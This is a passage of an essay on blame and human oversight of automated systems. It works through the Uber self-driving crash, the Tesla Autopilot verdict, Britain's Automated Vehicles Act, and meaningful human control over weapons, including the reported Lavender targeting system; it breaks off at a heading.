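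Not knowing how much each answer affected the result is less of a problem for blame than for compensation. Blame depends on whether the official took proper care at each step, and a good record of the exchange can show this. If Els told the software that a payslip was missing when it was in the file, she made a careless mistake, however much or little it changed the final score.

### What a signature proves

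Suppose Els, a benefits official, can see why the software flagged a family, has half an hour to review the file, and can continue the payments. If she signs without opening the file, and the family loses its benefits because of an error she would have found, she is to blame. She controlled the outcome, and it was her own fault that she didn't know about the error. Her signature is good evidence of her responsibility because the decision was really hers.

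Now suppose she sees only the score, has three minutes to decide, and knows that her manager reverses every override. Her signature is then little evidence that she controlled the decision. Whoever designed the review is mainly at fault, if they could have foreseen the result. They usually could, because an agency that withholds the reasons for a score knows that its officials don't have them. The EU AI Act reflects this by requiring deployers to give overseers competence, authority and support.

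Even in this second case, Els, like Nora, deserves some blame if she signs a false statement that she has "examined the evidence". If distressed parents keep phoning her with documents that contradict the score, she also has reason to suspect that the process is harming people. She should then report the problem or ask for the reasons, even if she cannot change the result herself. How much blame she deserves for staying silent depends on what she would lose by speaking up and whether anyone would listen.

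The Dutch officials' responsibility therefore differs from one decision to another. An official who did not know that citizenship had raised a family's score is not to blame for the model's discrimination, unless she had some reason to suspect it. But if she called parents fraudsters because a signature was missing, her ignorance of how the score was calculated is no excuse, because she knew how minor the error was. She might have a different excuse if binding rules left her no choice, in which case more of the fault lies with the people who wrote or enforced the rules. Officials who singled out everyone with a particular nationality can't blame the model.

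The managers and ministers had less contact with the families but more control over the process. They could have ended the automatic suspensions, told officials the reasons for a score, and dropped the requirement that fraud detection pay for itself. Those who received the warnings of 2016 and 2017 could hardly claim afterwards that the financial harm was unforeseeable. But the warnings were about debt, and they do not prove that any particular minister knew about the discrimination.

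An agency that wants to rely on an official's signature should also keep records of how the official reviewed each case. If the records show that Els opened the payslips, wrote down her reasons and restored payments to families whom the software had wrongly flagged, the agency can reasonably treat her decisions as her own. If they show instead that she approved 200 files in an hour, the agency should find out who assigned her that workload.

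## The safety driver and the fatal crash

The safety driver of a self-driving test car may have only a few seconds to notice and correct a software mistake, whereas an official reviewing a benefits file can stop to think if her employer gives her the time. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Uber's software was driving. Rafaela Vasquez sat at the wheel, and her job was to take over if the software failed.

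### The last six seconds

The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 44 mph on a road with working streetlights. Herzberg was crossing from the left at a place with no crosswalk. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

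| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | The software did not expect her to enter the car's path. Vasquez had just looked down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | The software treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | It first treated her as stationary, then as driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Its prediction switched between those two paths |
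| 2.6 | Bicycle | It again predicted no movement, then travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | She was partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | She was fully in the car's path, and it was too late to steer around her |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounded and the software planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Vasquez turned the wheel |

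Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been. A person who sees someone at three successive points across a road will infer that she is crossing it, but the software treated her as a new object after each reclassification. Uber had also not programmed it to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

When the software finally detected the emergency, it held off braking for one second and gave Vasquez no warning. Uber had added this pause to keep false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if a deceleration of 0.71 g or less could avoid the collision (g is the acceleration due to gravity). By a rough calculation, braking from the start of the pause would have needed about 0.85 g to stop the car in time. That was above the software's limit but slightly below the 0.92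 g that police found the car could reach on that road. Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's engineers had set both to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its systems switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

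### What the driver was doing

Footage from a camera inside the car shows that Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for nearly 11 of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, or 34% of the time. On her first loop of the route, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the road where the crash later happened. At 45 mph a car covers a third of a mile in that time. Before the crash she looked down for about five seconds and raised her eyes about one second before the impact.

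Records from a streaming service show that Vasquez's account was playing a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which operators reported events to Uber, but the tablet had recorded no such use. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said instead that the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee. If Uber expected its drivers to read messages on the road, that would count against Uber, but it would do little to reduce Vasquez's blame, since she was still not watching the road.

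The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. The range is wide because the car was coming out of a long curve when the radar detected her, and drivers on a curve tend not to look beyond their own lane. The car reached the straight section of road 3.9 seconds before the impact, and an attentive driver would normally have had her in view from then on.

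### How Uber came to depend on one person

Vasquez was the last safeguard because Uber had removed or weakened several others. Uber had reasons for some of these decisions, and it reversed them after the crash.

| Uber's decision | Its reason | What it did after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off Volvo's warning and braking systems | The two sets of radars could interfere, and the brakes could not rank competing commands | Changed its radar frequency and kept Volvo's systems on |
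| Hold off emergency braking for one second | To avoid reacting to false alarms | Removed the pause |
| Put one operator in each car instead of two | To run more cars, since the new tablet had made reporting easier | Put two in each car again |
| Rarely watch the video of its drivers | None recorded | Installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away and alerts her supervisor |

A later improvement does not prove that the earlier arrangement was careless, because people learn from accidents. Changing the radars took engineering work that Uber may not have been able to do quickly. But it could have driven its test cars more slowly in the meantime. It had been testing at up to 45 mph, and when it resumed testing, it limited the cars to 25 mph.

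The failure to watch the videos is the hardest to defend. Uber employed 254 operators and 16 supervisors in Tempe. Watching ten minutes of video of each operator every week would have taken about 42 hours a week in total, or less than three hours per supervisor. Ten minutes of a trip like Vasquez's last one would have been enough to reveal her inattention. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had looked at a video of her before the crash.

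### One conviction and no charge against the company

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county to avoid a conflict of interest. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), concluded in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She cited a thorough review of the evidence but gave no other explanation. She returned the rest of the case and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

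Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to newmobility.news' *Driver convicted for deadly accident in Uber’s self-driving car* (2023), the original charge could have brought up to eight years in prison. Her lawyer told the judge that Uber should share the blame for leaving her alone in the car. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

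No court weighed these arguments at a trial. Uber also settled with Herzberg's family within days and, as Fortune (2018) pointed out, avoided a civil ruling on liability. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and ineffective oversight of its drivers as contributing factors. But the NTSB does not assign blame, and its findings of probable cause describe how an accident happened.

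### Control and knowledge, for the driver and for the company

Vasquez met the control condition. She could take over instantly by touching the brake or turning the wheel, nothing blocked her view, and an attentive driver would probably have had enough time to prevent the crash. One second before the impact, Vasquez could no longer prevent it, but her responsibility traces back to her decision to look away.

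She also knew enough about the risks. She had at least three weeks of training, which covered the software's limits and included dummies that stepped into the road. She told investigators that she routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. She knew that someone might be in the road that night, even though she could not have known it would be Herzberg. Uber banned phone use at the wheel and dismissed people for it. True Story Award's *I'm the Operator* describes a poster in Uber's garage that showed a driver staring at a phone, with the words "It Can Wait". If she was watching a show, she probably satisfies even Rosen and Zimmerman's demanding test, because it is hard to believe she thought this was allowed.

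Uber also meets both conditions, and it had broader control than she did. It chose the software's braking rules, the number of people in the car and how closely to supervise them. It tested software that did not account for pedestrians away from crosswalks, even though it trained its operators to expect them. It also knew that operators used their phones, because although it seldom checked the videos, it had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

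It is harder to say who within Uber was at fault. The engineer who added the one-second pause may have assumed that there would be two people in the car, and the manager who removed the second person may not have known about the pause. Uber had no safety division, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager. If nobody had the job of assessing these risks together, each employee may have a partial excuse. The people who ran the company do not have that excuse, since they could have given someone the job.

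### How well people can watch a machine

One defence of Vasquez is that Uber asked her to do something people cannot do well. In a 1940s experiment, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour. The NTSB cites later research on air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring, and concludes that people are "very poor" at watching automation for failures. They are worse at it when failures are rare, so a safety driver becomes less reliable as the software improves.

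Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Uber's rules required her to keep her hands hovering above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and allowed up to four and a half hours of driving before a compulsory break. Uber cut this limit to two hours after the crash. The NTSB treats her distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", in which people who supervise a system that rarely fails pay less attention to it.

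This explains her conduct more than it excuses it. Someone whose mind wanders after half an hour of watching an empty road has not chosen to stop paying attention. Vasquez, however, put a phone in the console before the trip began, and she was already glancing down at something there before she reached a public road. The tedium of 73 earlier trips may have made the temptation stronger, which mitigates her blame somewhat, but someone who knows a job is dull can still put her phone away.

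The same research counts against Uber, because complacency was a well-documented risk and a company that relies on human attention has to check that its drivers are attentive. Uber cannot excuse itself by pointing out that Vasquez broke its rules, since it could foresee that some drivers would.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how people may wrongly hold a human responsible for an action when that person had limited control over an automated system. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the technology instead, "at the expense of the nearest human operator". Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) gives the example of airline pilots, who remain legally responsible for a flight even while software controls almost everything the plane does.

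*This morning's Observer column*, a post on John Naughton's blog Memex, counts Uber's safety driver among such people, along with the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of a crashed Air France flight. One objection is that Vasquez could have looked at the road. If she had enough control to prevent the death and carelessly failed to use it, blaming her is not a mistake.

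The objection shows that she was not blameless, but it would not hold for an attentive driver. If another operator watched the road for 39 minutes with her phone switched off, then lost concentration for four seconds and hit a pedestrian, she would have done about as well as anyone could expect. Blaming her for the death would be a clear case of what Elish describes.

The objection also doesn't address Elish's point that a crumple zone protects the system, because blaming the operator draws attention away from everyone else. Vasquez can deserve all the blame she received while Uber received less than it deserved. The criminal law blamed Uber too little, since it convicted only Vasquez, who had the least power over how Uber ran its tests. The NTSB's investigation avoided this because it examined Uber's failings at length and led to changes in how the company worked.

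Some critics think even the NTSB was too hard on her. Visual Expert, a website that analyses accidents, argues that the agency's conclusion contradicts its own discussion of how much worse people perform when supervising a self-driving car than when driving. This argument has some merit, because the estimate of two to four seconds is for an attentive driver, and an attentive supervisor might need longer to realise that the car was not going to brake. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* similarly asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation.

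But watching the road demands much less than responding instantly, and Vasquez did not do it. If a careful supervisor might also have hit Herzberg, that weakens the case that Vasquez's inattention caused the death, but not the case that she took a serious risk with other people's lives. Endangerment, to which she pleaded guilty, is the offence of recklessly creating such a risk, so it fits the evidence better than homicide does.

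### Benavides v. Tesla

Unlike Vasquez, who was an employee testing unfinished software, George McGee was a customer driving his own car. On 25 April 2019, he was driving his Model S in Florida with Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car went past a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph. It hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. These details come from 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report.

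In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It still ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million. Of that, about $43 million was compensation, roughly a third of the victims' total loss, and $200 million was punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support the appeal. They want the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce them to about $129 million. In the latest filing, from November 2026, Tesla argues that McGee's recklessness caused the crash and that the car had no defect (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The court had not yet ruled.

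Carmakers have a fair complaint if the verdict means they must pay whenever a customer drives recklessly. Kang (2026), in *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*, reports that a manufacturers' association made this argument to the court. The victims' side answers that Tesla contributed to the recklessness. According to Curley (2026), in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, they say the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that the car was defective.

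The jury's percentages determine how much each party pays and don't measure how much blame each deserves. A maker can owe compensation without having been careless, as under the EU's Product Liability Directive, but punitive damages are hard to justify unless it did something seriously wrong.

### What a driver can reasonably believe

A driver-assistance system can steer a car and control its speed, but it relies on the driver to keep watching. Whether a driver who stops watching is to blame depends partly on what he believed the car would do and whether that belief was reasonable, both of which the manufacturer influences.

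Suppose two people buy identical cars. The first sees advertisements in which nobody touches the wheel, and the salesman tells him that the car stops at junctions. The second is clearly warned that it does not. Both look away and drive through a red light. The first has a partial excuse that the second lacks, because someone he had reason to trust misled him about what the car does. His excuse weakens with experience, because after a month of braking for red lights himself every day, he can no longer reasonably believe the salesman.

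A name like "Autopilot" is weaker evidence than an explicit promise. Airline pilots keep supervising their autopilots, so someone who knows that might take the name as a reason to stay alert. But many buyers don't know it, and a company that sells to the public has to consider how ordinary customers will understand the word.

Design can mislead people as well. If a driver can look down for half a minute without the car reacting, and nothing bad happens, he learns that looking down is safe. The manufacturer can discourage this habit with a camera that sounds an alarm after a few seconds. It can also prevent the system from starting on unsuitable roads. Uber's software had faults, but it would start only on routes that the company had mapped.

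Manufacturers had notice of this problem before McGee's crash. A Tesla driver had died in Florida in 2016 while using Autopilot, and the NTSB found that inattention and overreliance on the automation were part of the probable cause. It then recommended that six manufacturers develop better ways to detect whether a driver was paying attention. After that, any of them would have had difficulty claiming that they could not have foreseen a driver trusting the system too much.

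None of this excuses McGee entirely. Even a driver who believes his car will brake for obstacles should know that it is dangerous to go through a junction at 62 mph without looking. Vasquez can rely on this excuse even less, because Uber had trained her to expect the software to fail.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to settle in advance when a person in the driver's seat stops being responsible for the driving. Under the Act, the British government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if the vehicle can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it in case they need to intervene immediately. The government must set the safety standard, which is intended to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

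Under the Act, the "user-in-charge" is the person in a position to take the controls while an authorised vehicle is driving itself. She is not criminally liable for how it drives. If it speeds or runs a red light, the regulator deals with the company behind the system (the "authorised self-driving entity") and can fine it or suspend its authorisation. The Act also makes it a crime for the company to give the authorities false safety information or withhold safety information from them, with heavier penalties if someone dies as a result. Injured people can claim from the vehicle's insurer, which can then seek the money from whoever was at fault.

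The user-in-charge keeps the duties that do not depend on steering or braking. She must be qualified and fit to drive, so she cannot be drunk, and she is responsible for matters such as insurance and making sure children wear seat belts. She must also be ready to respond to a transition demand, the vehicle's request that she take control within a set period.

Suppose the car is on a motorway at 70 mph, approaching roadworks it cannot handle, and the person in the driving seat has ten seconds to take over. The car signals that she must do so in a way she can perceive even if she is reading. It must keep driving safely for those ten seconds, in which it covers about 310 metres. If she takes the wheel, she becomes the driver, with a driver's ordinary liability. If she does nothing, the car must still cope safely, for example by stopping, but her immunity ends with the ten seconds and prosecutors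 could charge her over what follows. Vasquez, by comparison, had a fifth of a second between the alarm and the impact.

The Act would not have protected Vasquez or McGee. Uber's test car and Tesla's Autopilot both needed someone to watch the road and intervene, so neither could have qualified as self-driving, and anyone using such a system in Britain remains an ordinary driver. The Act also makes it an offence to market an unauthorised vehicle in a way likely to mislead people into thinking it can drive itself. A company can commit this offence even if no one crashes.

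The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. In 2025 it announced that small pilots of self-driving taxi and bus services could begin earlier, from spring 2026.

The scheme removes the need for hours of unbroken vigilance, the part of Vasquez's job that people do worst, but a smaller version of the problem remains at the handover. A user who has been reading for an hour may have her hands on the wheel within ten seconds and still not know that a motorcycle is beside her. If she hits it two seconds later, she is legally the driver, though she had little chance to see it. The company that built the car chose how long it gave her and what it showed her, and whether she deserves any blame depends on both.

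## The commander and the target list

Unlike a safety driver, who can look up and see the road, a commander who approves an air strike usually knows the target only from what other people or software have reported. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from a dispute about how much of the decision to strike an army may leave to a machine.

Article 36, a British organisation that works to limit the harm weapons cause, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The British government had promised that people would always control its weapons, and Article 36 objected that the government had not explained what control involved. It called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. Specifying individual attacks matters because a general who plans a campaign has some control over the whole war but may have none over a particular strike.

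Article 36's early papers listed three requirements. The people responsible must have adequate information about the target area, the likely effects of the weapon, and why the target was suggested. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. The first two requirements are close to the knowledge and control conditions for blame. Article 36 later conceded that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would serve as well as "meaningful", since each leaves open how much control is enough.

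Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre tried to answer that question in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), written for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. They warned against a standard so strict that ordinary weapons would fail it, since soldiers have long used weapons that they cannot steer or recall after firing. On their account, control has three parts:

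- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that the attack is lawful.
- Designers have tested the weapon and the army has trained its operators, so that they can control it effectively.

Much of the work the third part requires must be done long before the battle. Horowitz and Scharre did not specify how much an operator has to know, or how long a weapon may search for a target after she has launched it.

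### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States prefers a different phrase in Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, which requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive dates from 2012, and the current version from January 2023. A 2018 US government paper said that the appropriate level can vary between weapons, and even between functions of the same weapon.

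"Judgment" is a weaker requirement than "control", because an officer exercises judgment when she decides where, when and why to use a weapon, even if she cannot influence it afterwards. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets detailed duties of care for weapons with autonomous functions. The department must test these weapons in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt. A weapon that cannot keep to the time and area its commander intended must break off the attack or ask an operator for further input. Operators need training in the weapon's limits and an interface they can readily understand. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, the department must test it again. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though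 the deputy secretary can waive these reviews in an urgent military need.

The directive classifies weapons by what the operator does. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has selected, while an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself once someone has activated it. An autonomous weapon is human-supervised if an operator can watch it and halt an engagement. An American statement to UN weapons talks, *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), gives the example of a missile that can recognise tanks. The missile is semi-autonomous when the operator fires it at a tank she has picked out, and autonomous when she sends it to circle over an area and find a tank by itself.

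Software that only recommends targets is not a weapon at all. The best-known example is Lavender, which the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza.

### What was reported about Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner Local Call published an account of Lavender by the journalist Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described software that had learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad and then rated most of Gaza's residents from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people.

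According to these sources, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that the software was right about 90% of the time. After this check, about two weeks into the war, the army let officers adopt the software's lists without examining the data or reasons behind each choice. One source recalled spending 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, since the militant groups had no women in their military wings. He thought he added nothing except a stamp of approval.

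They said the software sometimes wrongly marked police officers and civil defence workers, whose patterns of communication resembled those of militants, or a man who shared a militant's name, or someone using a phone that a militant had once owned. A second system alerted officers when a marked man entered his home, and the air force often bombed him there. Sources said that in the early weeks the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

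The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. It said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful. It also denied attacking when it expected excessive civilian harm.

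Outsiders cannot settle this disagreement, because the sources are anonymous and the army has not published its records. The two accounts are also partly compatible. An army can require an independent examination while its officers spend 20 seconds on one, much as public officials can sign decisions they have no chance to change. The directive the army cited is evidence of what it expected of its analysts, but not of how they worked.

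### What twenty seconds adds up to

Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days for one officer. The table shows how long slower reviews would take a team of 50 officers, each working ten hours a day.

| Time per name | Total hours | Days for 50 officers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 0.4 |
| 5 minutes | 3,083 | 6 |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 | 37 |
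| 2 hours | 74,000 | 148 |

The team of 50 is invented, and the army did not necessarily review or attack everyone on the list, but the calculation gives a sense of scale. Reviewing every name for half an hour would have been a large but not impossible job for an army fighting a war of many months.

If one name in ten was wrong, the list contained about 3,700 people who were not militants. Checking that each person was male would have removed few of them. If 100 of every 1,000 names are mistaken and ten of those belong to women, rejecting the ten leaves 90 mistakes among 990 names, and the error rate falls from 10% to 9.1%. Finding out whether a man had recently been given someone else's phone would have done far more good, but that takes longer than 20 seconds.

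### Feasible precautions

The law of armed conflict has its own standard of due diligence. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take feasible precautions to avoid or minimise civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol, but lawyers widely regard the duty to verify as binding on every state.

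"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. A platoon under fire may have seconds to decide. An officer who plans to bomb a man at home that night normally has longer, so the law requires more of her. Setting a high daily quota of targets does not make a better check unfeasible unless there is a military need for the quota.

In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the law professor Aurel Sari divides verification into four tasks. The attacker gathers information about the target, assesses how reliable it is, decides whether the target is lawful, and confirms that the person or object about to be struck is the one she assessed. She can know that rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the vehicle on the screen is a launcher or a civilian van.

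According to the sources, officers who used Lavender left most of the first three tasks to the software. They still chose to strike a particular man, so the law required at least as much of them as if a colleague had given them his name.

### What a commander has to know about errors

Suppose a commander, Ines, receives from her staff a list of suspected fighters compiled by software with an error rate of 10%. She cannot tell which names are wrong. But if she approves strikes on 100 of them without further checks, the chance that all 100 are fighters is about one in 38,000, assuming the errors are independent. She can foresee that she will kill people by mistake, though not whom. She could plead ignorance only on the strict view of foresight, which requires a person to anticipate the particular harm.

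The law also presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. It doesn't specify how much doubt as a percentage, and some states, including Britain, hold that the doubt must be substantial. So an average error rate of 10% may not make a strike unlawful by itself, especially if analysts without the software would make more mistakes. But that error rate makes it hard to justify skipping a quick check that would catch many of the errors.

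An average figure can also mislead her. Suppose the software scores 500,000 men, of whom 30,000 are fighters. At a high threshold, it marks 27,000 fighters and 3,000 other men, so 10% of the men on its list are not fighters. Her superiors then want more targets, so someone lowers the threshold. The software now marks 28,500 fighters and 9,500 other men, which raises the share who are not fighters to 25%.

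| | Fighters marked | Others marked | Share of names that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 27,000 | 3,000 | 10% |
| Low threshold | 28,500 | 9,500 | 25% |
| Names added by lowering it | 1,500 | 6,500 | 81% |

If Ines relies on the original test, she will think nine in ten of the new names are fighters, when fewer than two in ten are. The sources told *+972 Magazine* that the threshold for Lavender changed with the army's demand for targets.

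Before she relies on such a list, Ines has to know how often it is wrong at the threshold her staff now use. She should ask what the testers counted as a correct answer, because a test that counts civil defence workers as militants will not detect when the software makes the same mistake. She also needs to know which groups the software tends to get wrong, whether people have changed their phones or homes since the test, and how many errors her own officers catch. She does not have to understand the mathematics. A commander can order a technician to explain it, and can refuse to use the list if nobody can.

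### Command responsibility

Ines may be responsible for her officers' conduct as well as her own. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a military commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under her effective control if she knew of them or "should have known", and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The crimes must also result from her failure to control her forces properly.

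Courts have disagreed about how much a commander has to find out. In the *Čelebići* case in 2001, the appeals judges of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that under an older standard, "had reason to know", a superior is liable only if information available to him would have put him on notice. They held that he has no general duty to look for such information. In 2009, judges of the International Criminal Court read "should have known" as requiring more active inquiry.

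Suppose Ines never receives the test report because she never asked for one. The *Čelebići* standard might excuse her, but the newer one might not, since her ignorance would be culpable. If the report is lying unread on her desk, neither standard would excuse her.

Both standards require that someone under her command committed a crime, and war crimes usually require more than carelessness. The Yugoslavia tribunal held that a reckless attack on civilians could be enough, but many lawyers think the International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent or knowledge. Under that statute, an officer who honestly but carelessly approves the wrong man as a target may have committed no crime, and Ines would then have no crime of his to answer for. She can still be blameworthy for running a careless system, and her state can still owe compensation.

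Weapons that select their own targets make blame harder to assign. A machine cannot commit a crime, so a commander is not criminally responsible for its actions in the way she could be for a soldier's crimes. Prosecutors would have to show that she or another person acted criminally in designing, launching or failing to stop the weapon. Sparrow's argument that nobody can fairly be held responsible for a killing by an autonomous weapon is strongest when everyone involved took proper care.

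### The start button

One reply is the "Start Button" argument, set out in a 2025 paper, that whoever activates an autonomous system keeps control of it. On this view, an autonomous weapon is never beyond human control, because it does nothing until a person decides to use it.

NSCAI, a commission that advised the US government on AI and national security, similarly argued that once a person authorises an engagement "against a target or group of targets", a weapon can complete the later steps without removing human accountability. This position is more cautious than the Start Button argument because it requires the person to approve the targets, not merely switch the weapon on.

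The obvious objection is that starting something is not the same as controlling it. Someone who pushes a boulder down a hill may be to blame for whatever it hits, but she cannot direct it once it is moving. A defender could answer that a rifleman controls his shot even though he cannot redirect the bullet. But a bullet goes more or less where he aims it, within a second or two, whereas an autonomous weapon may search for hours and strike something that was not there at launch.

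Sari gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that an operator can launch without knowing where any target is. It circles over an area, listens for radar signals, compares them with a stored library of enemy systems, and dives on a match. If the radar goes silent, the weapon breaks off the attack. People have decided in advance which signals count as hostile and how close a match has to be, but the weapon identifies the particular radar it attacks. Sari concludes that the operator cannot complete the duty to verify at launch, because there is no particular target yet. The operator also cannot weigh the expected harm to bystanders without knowing who will be nearby.

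The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, draws a different conclusion from the same difficulty. As Sari describes its position, machines may never make the legal judgments, so the user must be satisfied at activation that every strike the weapon could make will be lawful. This is realistic only if the area, duration and kinds of target are strictly limited. Sari objects that if verification cannot be finished before launch and machines may not do any of it, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, which goes further than the ICRC does. He would let the weapon do part of the verification, provided the operator can anticipate how it will do so and account for it afterwards. The weapon could also disengage whenever it meets a situation it cannot assess, though that would make it less useful.

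The dispute is easier to resolve for blame than for law. An operator who sends a Harpy for twenty minutes over a stretch of sea where the only radars belong to enemy warships controls the outcome nearly as well as the rifleman does. If she sends it over a city for six hours, she controls the launch but very little of what follows. She can be to blame for launching it in either case. But the Start Button argument cannot show that pressing the button gave her control over each strike, or that she took enough care before pressing it. She can meet the tracing test of meaningful control if she understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for it, but launching it does nothing to meet the other test, that the weapon track the right reasons.

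### What the expert group agreed in September 2026

States have debated autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus. In September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements for a possible instrument. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, listed them as a description of the weapons, prohibitions and regulations under existing law, a requirement of control and human judgment, measures to reduce risk, and measures on accountability, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

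The description covers weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention. According to another United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said that whether a weapon fits the description depends on what it can do, not on its purpose. He added that a weapon still fits if an army chooses a category of target, such as tanks, and lets the weapon decide which objects belong to it.

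The experts argued at length over the order of two terms. The draft had required "human judgment and control", and the final text has "control and human judgment". In the debate recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel explained that the old order might suggest continuous human control of the weapon. Singapore said the text should avoid suggesting this because an air-defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. Norway was sceptical of the change. It accepted that constant direct control was unnecessary, but argued that a decision made before activation is not always enough, because commanders must reassess an attack when circumstances change.

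Pakistan's objection comes closest to distinguishing control from due diligence. Its delegate said that if people only have to act with care, a diligent commander has done her duty "whatever the system was capable of doing". He described care as a standard of conduct and capacity as an ability to act, and wanted the text to require both. This seems right, since a careful commander with an uncontrollable weapon may deserve no blame, and that is a reason not to give her the weapon.

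Some requirements were cut before the experts adopted the text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening it. The final version omits references to ethical considerations and to the design and development of weapons, and no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had urged states to keep the last four. They matter for blame because a commander cannot learn a weapon's limits if its designers did not make its behaviour predictable, and investigators need traces to find out who was careless. The text still requires that people be able to understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects.

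### For and against a treaty

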